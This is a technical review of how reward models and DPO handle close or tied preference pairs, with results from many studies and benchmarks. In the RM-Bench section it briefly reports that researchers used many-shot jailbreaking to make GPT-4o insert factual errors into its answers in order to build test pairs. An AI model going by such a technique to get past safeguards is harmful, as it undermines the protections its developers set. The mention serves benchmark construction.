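Near-unanimous pairs seem to have taught the model to recognise factual errors, while the mixed set taught it more about organisation and the choice of content. Each result comes from a single set of 2,000 pairs, and the random set gave a different balance from either. Still, a developer who keeps only clear preferences may get a reward model that spots large faults well but judges finer qualities poorly. The failure of the lowest-agreement set is weaker evidence against using such pairs than it seems, because their labels were close to random. Training on the vote shares might have given a better result.

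### Ties and learned thresholds

A tie is direct evidence that a pair is close, but the plain loss has no place for it. Statisticians have had two standard ways of adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model since about 1970. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that a judge reports a preference only if the difference exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $d$ now standing for A's score minus B's,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\tau), \quad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\tau),$$

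and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson instead gave ties their own term:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}, \quad P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}.$$

Davidson's version keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between A and B among judgments that aren't ties. If both versions give 30 per cent ties for two equal responses, both still give about 30 per cent at a score difference of 0.2. At a difference of 2, Rao–Kupper gives 13 per cent and Davidson gives 22 per cent. The choice therefore matters little for close pairs and more for clear ones. In both versions, the loss for a recorded tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties pulls scores together, while training on preferences pushes them apart.

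The Rao–Kupper probability of a preference, $\sigma(d-\tau)$, has the same form as Meta's margin loss. But the margin loss has no term for ties, so only contradictory labels pull the scores back together.

Afsharrad and colleagues extended the threshold idea to the full scale of strength labels. For a scale from −3 to 3, training finds six thresholds that divide the possible reward differences into seven ranges, one for each label. If the thresholds are symmetric around zero, the middle range works like a Rao–Kupper tie. The loss for a label is the negative log probability of landing in its range. A "slightly better" label therefore pushes the difference up if too small and down if too large. The developer doesn't have to choose margins or targets by hand.

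They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested each on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. In the other five, the best score came from margins, weights, soft labels or another threshold method.

Predicting the strength itself was harder. On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact label 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. Always answering "no preference" would come within one level about 55 per cent of the time, if these pairs have the distribution that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report. The researchers also trained reward models with margins, weights or soft labels and fitted thresholds to them afterwards. The best of these came within one level 49 per cent of the time. They had all used the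 strength labels in training too, so the first model's advantage seems to come from learning the thresholds and the scores together.

Afsharrad and colleagues also found that when their model scored the wrong response higher, the gap averaged 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for a model trained with the plain loss. Smaller gaps are desirable in close cases, but the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. The two models' scores may not be on the same scale, and the researchers trained for eight passes over the data, which makes extreme scores more likely with the plain loss.

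### ResponseRank

A developer can look for signs of a preference's strength in data the annotation process already records, rather than ask raters how strong it is. People tend to choose faster and agree more often when one option is much better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using such signs without relying on their magnitude.

Response time by itself is a poor measure of strength, because some raters read faster than others and long responses take longer to read than short ones. Suppose one rater takes 20 seconds over the wire pair and 40 over the egg pair, while a slower rater takes 60 and 90. A method that used the times directly would treat the slow rater's choice about the wire as weaker than the fast rater's choice about the egg. ResponseRank avoids this by using only the fact that each rater was faster on the wire pair than on the egg pair.

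Agreement between raters is also a noisy measure of how strong a preference is. If the true split on a pair is 55 to 45, four raters will all agree 13 per cent of the time by chance, so some close pairs will look clear. Raters can disagree because they want different things, even if each has a strong preference.

The method works as follows:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups in which the sign of strength should mean the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one rater.
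2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, for example from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of exactly zero at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its reward differences, chosen minus rejected, reproduce the ranking.

The last step uses the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which each item's chance of coming next is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. With a stronger preference $d_1$ ranked above a weaker one $d_2$, the loss is

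$$-\log\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, since $e^0 = 1$. It keeps the differences positive, so the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones. A group with only one comparison has just the last term, the plain loss $-\log\sigma(d_2)$. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that indicate how strong the preference is with others that don't.

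If the wire pair has a difference of 2 and the egg pair has a difference of 0.2, the plain loss pushes those differences up by 0.12 and 0.45. Ranking the wire pair above the egg pair changes the pushes to 0.23 and 0.32. Like weighting, this method shifts some of the push from the close pair to the clear one, but it needs only the order of the two pairs.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with known preferences and simulated response times. It needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match the plain loss. When they put all the simulated raters into one group, most of the gain disappeared. A competing method that tried to predict preference strength directly from the response times did worse than a method that ignored them.

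They then trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair, and repeated each experiment with 30 different splits of the data. The results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, depended heavily on the sign of strength:

- Ranking by agreement among the four raters improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss. It matched the plain loss with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.
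- Ranking by whether the rater had called the preference clear or slight improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Ranking by response time performed poorly. MultiPref's raters also had to record categories and reasons, which may have obscured the time they spent choosing.

Part of the benefit does not come from preference strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, even a random ranking beat the plain loss after three passes over the data, apparently because it reduced overfitting. Random rankings gave no benefit on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there probably does reflect information in the raters' agreement. However, the main comparison has no soft-label baseline. A developer with four votes per pair could train directly on the vote shares, which might work as well as ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested policies in simulated control tasks, where results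 generally improved but often within the margin of error. They leave large-scale training of language models for later work.

### Whether strength labels help

Studies disagree on whether weighting or a margin makes better use of labels such as "slightly better". On the HelpSteer2 comparisons, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that weighting scored 1.2 points higher on RewardBench than a margin. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on HelpSteer2 and found the reverse, with 80.2 per cent for the margin and 75.7 for weighting. Across the 12 combinations they tested, weighting beat the margin seven times and lost five times. Their main comparison leaves out the plain loss, which ignores strength, so it doesn't show whether using strength helps at all. Lambert notes that training on the size of a preference has not become standard practice.

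The amount of data may explain some of this. With over a million comparisons, as Meta had, a reward model can learn which differences are small from contradictory labels on similar pairs. HelpSteer2-Preference had only 6,766 training pairs, so the stated strength of each preference added more information.

The source of the strength label probably matters too. One rater's "slightly better" depends on how that person uses the scale, and the small repeat test described earlier suggests that these judgments are barely stable over a few days. HelpSteer2-Preference averaged the strength ratings of several people who agreed on the winner. In ResponseRank, agreement among four people helped, but individual statements of strength hardly did. Both results would make sense if most of the useful information comes from asking several people.

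This gives a different reason to collect extra votes on close pairs. Five raters will rarely settle which egg answer is better, but a three-to-two vote is a good reason not to train the reward model as if one were certainly better. But extra votes cost as much as labels on new pairs, and none of these experiments compared four votes on each pair with one vote on four times as many pairs.

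## Should a language model be trained directly on close pairs?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so a misleading pair directly changes what the policy is likely to write.

### How DPO works

A language model gives each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, a probability that depends on the text so far. The log probability of a whole response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before training, the *reference model*, and measures how far training has moved each response $y$ from it:

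$$r(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ in answer to the prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. DPO treats $r(y)$ as the response's reward and puts it into the plain loss for reward models. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

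$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\bigr).$$

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out the update token by token. Each step pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one. The pushes all have the same weight, which shrinks as the reward difference grows.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13 if the preferred response's log probability rises by 10 and the other's falls by 10. The loss drops by the same amount if the preferred response's log probability falls by 10 and the other's falls by 30, but the policy is then about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response than it was before.

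The probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall during DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a small model, GPT-2 Medium, during DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first and thousandth passes over the data, the average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones.

Training can improve the loss while making the preferred responses less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses paraphrase the preferred one, but they may instead mean the opposite.

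### How "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues showed the effect by training models on one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and on one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose. The preferred token also became less likely when the two tokens had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" over "No", but the lost probability then went mostly to variants of the preferred token, such as a lower-case "yes".

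A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In their explanation, DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's numbers minus the rejected token's. The subtraction removes whatever the two tokens have in common, which may be most of their meaning.

Suppose each token has only one number, on a scale from denial to agreement, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is +1, which points towards agreement. One step in that direction changes the raw score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. If the model began with probabilities of 0.05 for "Never", 0.85 for "No" and 0.10 for "Yes", it now has 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. DPO's loss has improved, because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times, but both have lost probability to "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own numbers, which pushes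 the probability of "No" up, so it does not always fall.

### Words that both responses share

Longer responses add another mechanism. The two responses about the green-and-yellow wire both begin "Connect it to the". *TAB-PO* (2026) explains that DPO's upward and downward pushes on these words cancel exactly, because the same words follow the same text. DPO then correctly pushes "earth" up and "live" down. Both responses end with "pin", but the preceding text differs, so the pushes need not cancel. DPO pushes "pin" up after "earth" and down after "live".

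The downward push can be stronger than the upward push. The push on a token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability. If the policy gives "pin" a probability of 0.95 after "earth" and 0.70 after "live", the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.30. The two contexts are nearly identical, so the network's internal states are probably similar too, and the push against "pin" after "live" also makes it less likely after "earth". In a long response with one early change, this could happen at hundreds of the words that the two responses share.

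*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several research groups blame similar pairs for displacement but measure similarity differently. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) attributes displacement to pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Its version of DPO adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *TD-DPO* (2026) instead weights shared and differing tokens separately.

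Razin and colleagues tested edit distance on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from a language model. They trained on sets of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, and preferred responses became more likely at nearly every level. A measure based on the model's internal states put the five sets in exactly the right order. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the measure is

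$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A higher CHES score means more displacement. UltraFeedback's responses come from various models that answered independently, so the dataset probably contains few long minimal pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the mechanism for pairs made by changing one word of a response.

Razin and colleagues also found displacement in a realistic task. They wanted two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, so they sampled two responses to each request and trained the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70 per cent of requests, both responses were already refusals, so a reward model picked which one to prefer. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33 per cent of the training requests, down from 74 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 55 per cent, down from 81 per cent. Picking between two refusals at random gave similar results, so the drop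 didn't depend on how the reward model chose between them.

Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and made refusals more common. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. For this task, the two responses in such a pair were close in quality as well as in the model's internal states, and training on these pairs did much more harm than wasting their labels would have.

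### Pairs with nearly equal ratings

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of responses in the UltraFeedback dataset whose ratings, on a scale up to 10, are close. It reports a gap below 1.0 in about half of the dataset's pairs. Its own counts suggest that the gap is below 1.0 in 31 per cent and below 1.5 in half, but close ratings are common either way.

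They divided the pairs into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 at random from each group and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. The model trained on the widest gaps did best, and the one trained on the narrowest did worst. With narrow gaps, the model also learned more slowly and separated preferred from rejected responses less well.

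Pang and colleagues suspected that narrow-gap pairs would still be useful with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest and applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it switches to *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the policy to imitate the preferred response without using the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

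| Test | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, MixDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 9.4 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 16.8 | 36.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

MixDPO did much better on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard with the Llama model. SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that sorts pairs by difficulty and discards the hardest, reached 30.4 per cent with Llama, so much of MixDPO's gain before adjusting for length probably comes from how it orders and separates the pairs. The imitation stage mainly improved the length-adjusted result, which Pang and colleagues say is because it counters DPO's tendency towards long answers.

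The benefit also depends on the threshold at which the switch happens. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 cut Llama's length-adjusted win rate from 14.4 to 6.5 per cent, and raising it to 1.5 cut the rate to 3.8 per cent, about where the model had started. When the researchers exchanged the tenth of pairs with the narrowest gaps for the next-narrowest tenth, to imitate errors in the ratings, the win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

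The pairs below the threshold may not contain even small preferences. The two responses in one pair differ only in whether to infuse ideas "into" or "to" a session, and both are rated 8. All the ratings that Pang and colleagues print are multiples of 0.5, and the responses in each of their smallest-gap examples have equal ratings. When the gap is below 0.5, the "preferred" response therefore probably has the same rating as the other one. If so, MixDPO's results show that a little imitation of decent responses can help after DPO, but not that slight preferences are informative.

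Language models supplied the ratings and also judged these tests. If the rating model and GPT-4.1, the judge, favour the same style, wide-gap pairs will teach that style and GPT-4.1 will score it highly. Some improvement remains on six other tests, which have known answers and need no such judge. MixDPO's average on these was 0.7 points above DPO's with Llama and 2.2 points above with Mistral.

Pang and colleagues suggest that narrow-gap pairs do badly because similar responses cause likelihood displacement, but their own results are hard to reconcile with that. Responses with closer ratings tended to be less similar in meaning, as measured by a text-similarity model, though the researchers suspect that this result reflects a flaw in the model. Remedies for displacement also did worse than plain DPO. Pal and colleagues' penalty gave a length-adjusted win rate of 4.5 per cent, and filtering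 by CHES score gave 6.2 or 8.1 per cent, depending on how much data was kept. A simpler explanation is that the order of two nearly equal ratings is often arbitrary, so the language model learns little from the labels.

### Pairs made by revision

Revising a response can produce a pair with similar wording and a clear quality gap. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that models learn more from such pairs because they contain fewer irrelevant differences. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and GPT-4-turbo improve each answer while changing as little as possible. They used the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

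For comparison, they also had GPT-4-turbo write the preferred responses from scratch, or choose between two of Llama's own answers. They trained Llama on each set with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The table shows the best change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. Shared tokens are the tokens that appear in both responses, as a share of the tokens that appear in either.

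| Source of the preferred response | Shared tokens | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revision by GPT-4-turbo | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| The better of two Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

Training on revisions worked far better than training on new answers from the same strong model, with either loss and on both versions. Its advantage over training on pairs of Llama's own answers is less certain. With APO-zero, the advantage was 3 points in June but only 0.6 in August, and with plain DPO in June, training on Llama's own answers did better. Each score comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself, which inflates the results for every method.

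The originals and their revisions weren't minimal pairs either. Turning an original into its revision took 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,258 to turn one of Llama's answers into another. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three but also added praise for Paris as a culinary capital. The experiment supports revising a response over replacing it but doesn't show the effect of changing only one fact.

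### Small differences that all point the same way

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on the difference between two responses can improve a model that already writes better than both. They first tested this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B originally used 5.9 per answer, and training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number stayed close to 5.9.

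DPO doesn't stop when the policy matches the preferred response, since the loss keeps falling as the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses grows. A slight difference between responses can therefore have a large effect if it is in the same direction in every pair.

Geng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Nobody rated the individual answers. The trained model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on a dataset that used much stronger models and GPT-4o's ratings. Across 21 pairings of models, training helped more as the average rating gap widened, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 or 14 billion made the trained model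 worse, and it became less likely to give either answer.

A consistent difference need not be one in quality, however. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models also differ consistently in style. If the larger model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a program that looks only at that feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

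$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses headings in 70 per cent of its answers and the smaller in 30 per cent, headings alone predict the label 70 per cent of the time, and more data won't make them less predictive. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo2-1B-SFT on answers from several such pairings, and its average score fell by 0.1 points. Training on the original dataset, which has answers from many models ranked by an LLM judge, raised the score by 4.8 points. Geng and colleagues had succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, so the method's success seems to depend on which models a developer combines.

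The gap in quality between two models' responses also varies widely from pair to pair. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the reasoning in 16,500 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps worked at least as well as training on all of them. In a separate experiment, training a model to prefer wrong solutions to correct ones still slightly improved its mathematics, so not all of DPO's benefit comes from labelling the better solution as preferred.

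### Whether the findings conflict

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a split between researchers who want the widest possible quality gap and researchers who want minimal differences. A pair can have both a wide quality gap and minimal differences in wording, as the wire pair does. The results of Pang and colleagues and of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues are compatible because Pang's group varied the gap in ratings without controlling the wording, while D'Oosterlinck's group tried to keep the wording similar and let the reviser widen the quality gap as much as possible. A direct test would hold the human-judged quality gap constant and vary how much wording the two responses share.

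For now, there is a good case for leaving pairs like the two dinner refusals out of DPO, because the label is arbitrary and the refusal experiment shows that training on such pairs can do harm. The wire pair is worth keeping, but with a loss that also stops the probability of the preferred response from falling. There is reason to doubt claims that one such loss is best. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a study by Li in the same year found that none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

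Whichever loss they use, developers can check whether preferred responses become more or less likely during training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, across 16 training configurations, this change in likelihood was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than the reward difference or how often the policy ranked pairs correctly.

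The egg pair is the hardest case, because DPO treats its nearly random label like a firm preference. But if the preferred answer gives a reason in each of a thousand pairs, the policy can learn to give reasons. It may equally learn to write longer answers, unless the preferred answer is sometimes the shorter one.

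## How well do reward models tell close responses apart?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses where they already know which is better, as RewardBench does. Many early tests took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weaker model. A reward model can do well on such a test by rewarding the strong model's style.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) mostly removed this shortcut by having the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write both the correct and the wrong response in most pairs.

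### Hiding an error in a good answer

They made their pairs of factual answers in these steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 519 prompts about facts from AlpacaEval.
2. The researchers got GPT-4o to put factual errors into its own answers. Because models normally avoid this, they used *many-shot jailbreaking*, a long prompt with many examples of the unwanted behaviour.
3. Human annotators checked that the original answer was right and that the altered one really contained an error. The researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed. The paper gives the number that survived as 183 in one place and 129 in another.
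4. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in other styles. The originals were detailed and used Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarised that to make a short one.

For mathematics and programming, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to the same problem and kept one correct and one wrong. They checked the mathematics against known answers and the code by running tests. The safety part pairs refusals with answers that comply, so the differences are more obvious.

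Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, which makes nine comparisons:

| Correct response | Wrong response is short | Wrong response is detailed | Wrong response is detailed, with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well on easy, normal and hard pairs, while one that judged only length and formatting would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

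In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A second wrong answer repeats that error and adds a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer a score of 4.48, the first wrong answer 4.47 and the second 4.66.

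By the usual measure, the model ranked the one-word pair correctly, scoring the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. But on the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 0.01 means that 50.2 per cent of raters would pick the correct answer. The closing remark raised the score by 0.19, nineteen times as much as getting the fact right.

The two short answers about the cat, like the two about the wire, are a minimal pair with a large quality gap. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect an error in a response that otherwise looks good. It has no pairs like the egg answers, in which both responses are right and one is slightly better.

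### From below chance to 93 per cent

The leading reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1 per cent on RM-Bench but got 46.6 per cent of hard pairs right, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Its score of 95.7 per cent on safety raised the overall average; across chat, mathematics and code, it averaged only 61.5 per cent. On hard pairs in mathematics and code, it scored 28.4 and 30.7 per cent, which means it usually preferred the worse response.

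Scores have since risen considerably. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that the best of a new series of reward models from the same company scored 96.0 per cent on average and 93.5 per cent on hard pairs.

A rough calculation shows where the improvement came from. Suppose that being correct adds $c$ to the log odds that the reward model picks a response, and that having the more elaborate style adds $s$. If $a$ is the accuracy at each level, then

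$$\log\frac{a_{\text{easy}}}{1-a_{\text{easy}}} = c+s, \qquad \log\frac{a_{\text{normal}}}{1-a_{\text{normal}}} = c, \qquad \log\frac{a_{\text{hard}}}{1-a_{\text{hard}}} = c-s.$$

In the table, $c$ comes from the normal pairs and $s$ is half the gap between easy and hard pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, $c$ | Style, $s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
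| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| The same, with more training pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Style influenced the leading 2024 reward model as much as correctness did. In the best 2025 model, the effect of style is about half as large as it was in the 2024 model, and the effect of correctness is three times as large. Most of the gain on hard pairs therefore seems to come from greater sensitivity to errors rather than lower sensitivity to style. This calculation is crude because it pools obvious safety pairs with difficult mathematics pairs.

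The developer also reported the 2025 scores itself. It trained these models on pairs from more than 40 public collections, and RM-Bench takes many of its prompts from public tests, so some of the training data may resemble the test. An independent test with new prompts would provide better evidence.

RM-Bench's style levels don't isolate style perfectly either. In the chat part, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average 406 without Markdown and 489 with it. Someone might reasonably prefer a page of mostly accurate information with one error to a single correct sentence. The detailed wrong answers are also about 16 per cent longer than the detailed correct ones, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher loses some accuracy even on normal pairs.

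Liu, Yao and colleagues also judged the pairs with DPO's reward, which measures how far training has moved the policy towards a response. Across four training datasets, this reward was between 2.0 and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than a conventional reward model trained on the same data. When they left out the reference model and used only the policy's probabilities, accuracy was between 3.3 and 9.5 points lower than the conventional model's. Subtracting the reference model's log probability probably helps because it removes the part of the score that only reflects how ordinary the wording is.

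### Broken instructions and equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them from real users and not previously published. In most of the test, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and succeeds only if it scores the good one highest. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

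Two of its six parts are directly relevant to small differences. One tests *precise instruction following*. The researchers added an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" to each of 160 prompts, and used a program to find one response that obeys it and three that don't. They also checked by hand that obeying the instruction hadn't made the response worse in other ways. All four responses may be accurate and well written, but only one is acceptable.

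The other part, called *Ties*, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model's score depends on whether it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.2 and "brown" 3.9. The order is right, but the gap between "red" and "blue" is 0.8, while the gap between "blue" and "brown" is only 0.3. Training a policy on these scores would push it towards "red" more than it would push it away from "brown".

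These are some of the results:

| Reward model or LLM judge | Precise instructions | Ties | Average of all six parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, more training pairs | 67.8 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
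| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are more than a year old, and newer language models may judge better. There has been less change among dedicated reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still describes Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the leader on RewardBench 2.

Scores for precise instructions look worse than they are, because picking one response out of four is harder than picking one out of two. Under the Plackett–Luce model, 66 per cent when choosing among four corresponds to about 85 per cent on pairs, and 42 per cent to about 68. With only 160 prompts, the standard error is nearly four points. A short program can check most of these instructions almost perfectly, so a developer who wants a policy to obey them would do better to use one than to look for a better reward model.

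LMUnit does best on Ties, although its overall average is lower than Skywork's. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that it scores responses against a rubric whose items work like tests of a computer program. That may explain the result, since "red" and "blue" pass the same checks and so get similar scores. A rubric's inability to separate two good responses helps on Ties, but it is a weakness when comparing the kettle answers.

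A reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2 doesn't always include Ties, the subset that tests how it treats equally good answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves Ties out because its judges have to pick a single best response. Any method with that requirement has the same problem, and its reported average won't show how it treats equally good answers.

Training data affects which differences a reward model learns to detect. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, separately and together. With Tulu, it scored 75.4 per cent on factual errors and 76.2 per cent on whether a response stays on the subject. With Skywork, it scored lower on factual errors (62.5 per cent) but higher on staying on the subject (92.3 per cent). With both collections, it scored 74.3 and 90.7 per cent.

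They also found that a second pass over the data sometimes helped, and eight of their 18 best reward models were trained with two passes. This contrasts with the overfitting that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues saw after one pass, though on much larger datasets.

### Agreeing with people or with the facts

RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 mostly define the better response as the correct one, while Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) measures correctness and human preference separately. According to Malik and colleagues, one part of PPE contains votes by Arena users, and the other contains correct and incorrect responses to questions from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. PPE has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

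Liu, Zeng and colleagues report these scores:

| Reward model or LLM judge | Agreement with people | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| The same, with more training pairs | 79.8% | 87.2% |

A perfect reward model would score 100 per cent in the correctness column but not in the single-vote column, because people disagree. A model that hadn't seen the votes could reach 79.8 per cent on them only if two voters judging the same pair would agree at least 68 per cent of the time on average. That is plausible given the agreement rates in earlier studies, but unless people agree considerably more often than that, the model would have little room to improve. Alternatively, the training data may have contained some of the same votes or very similar ones.

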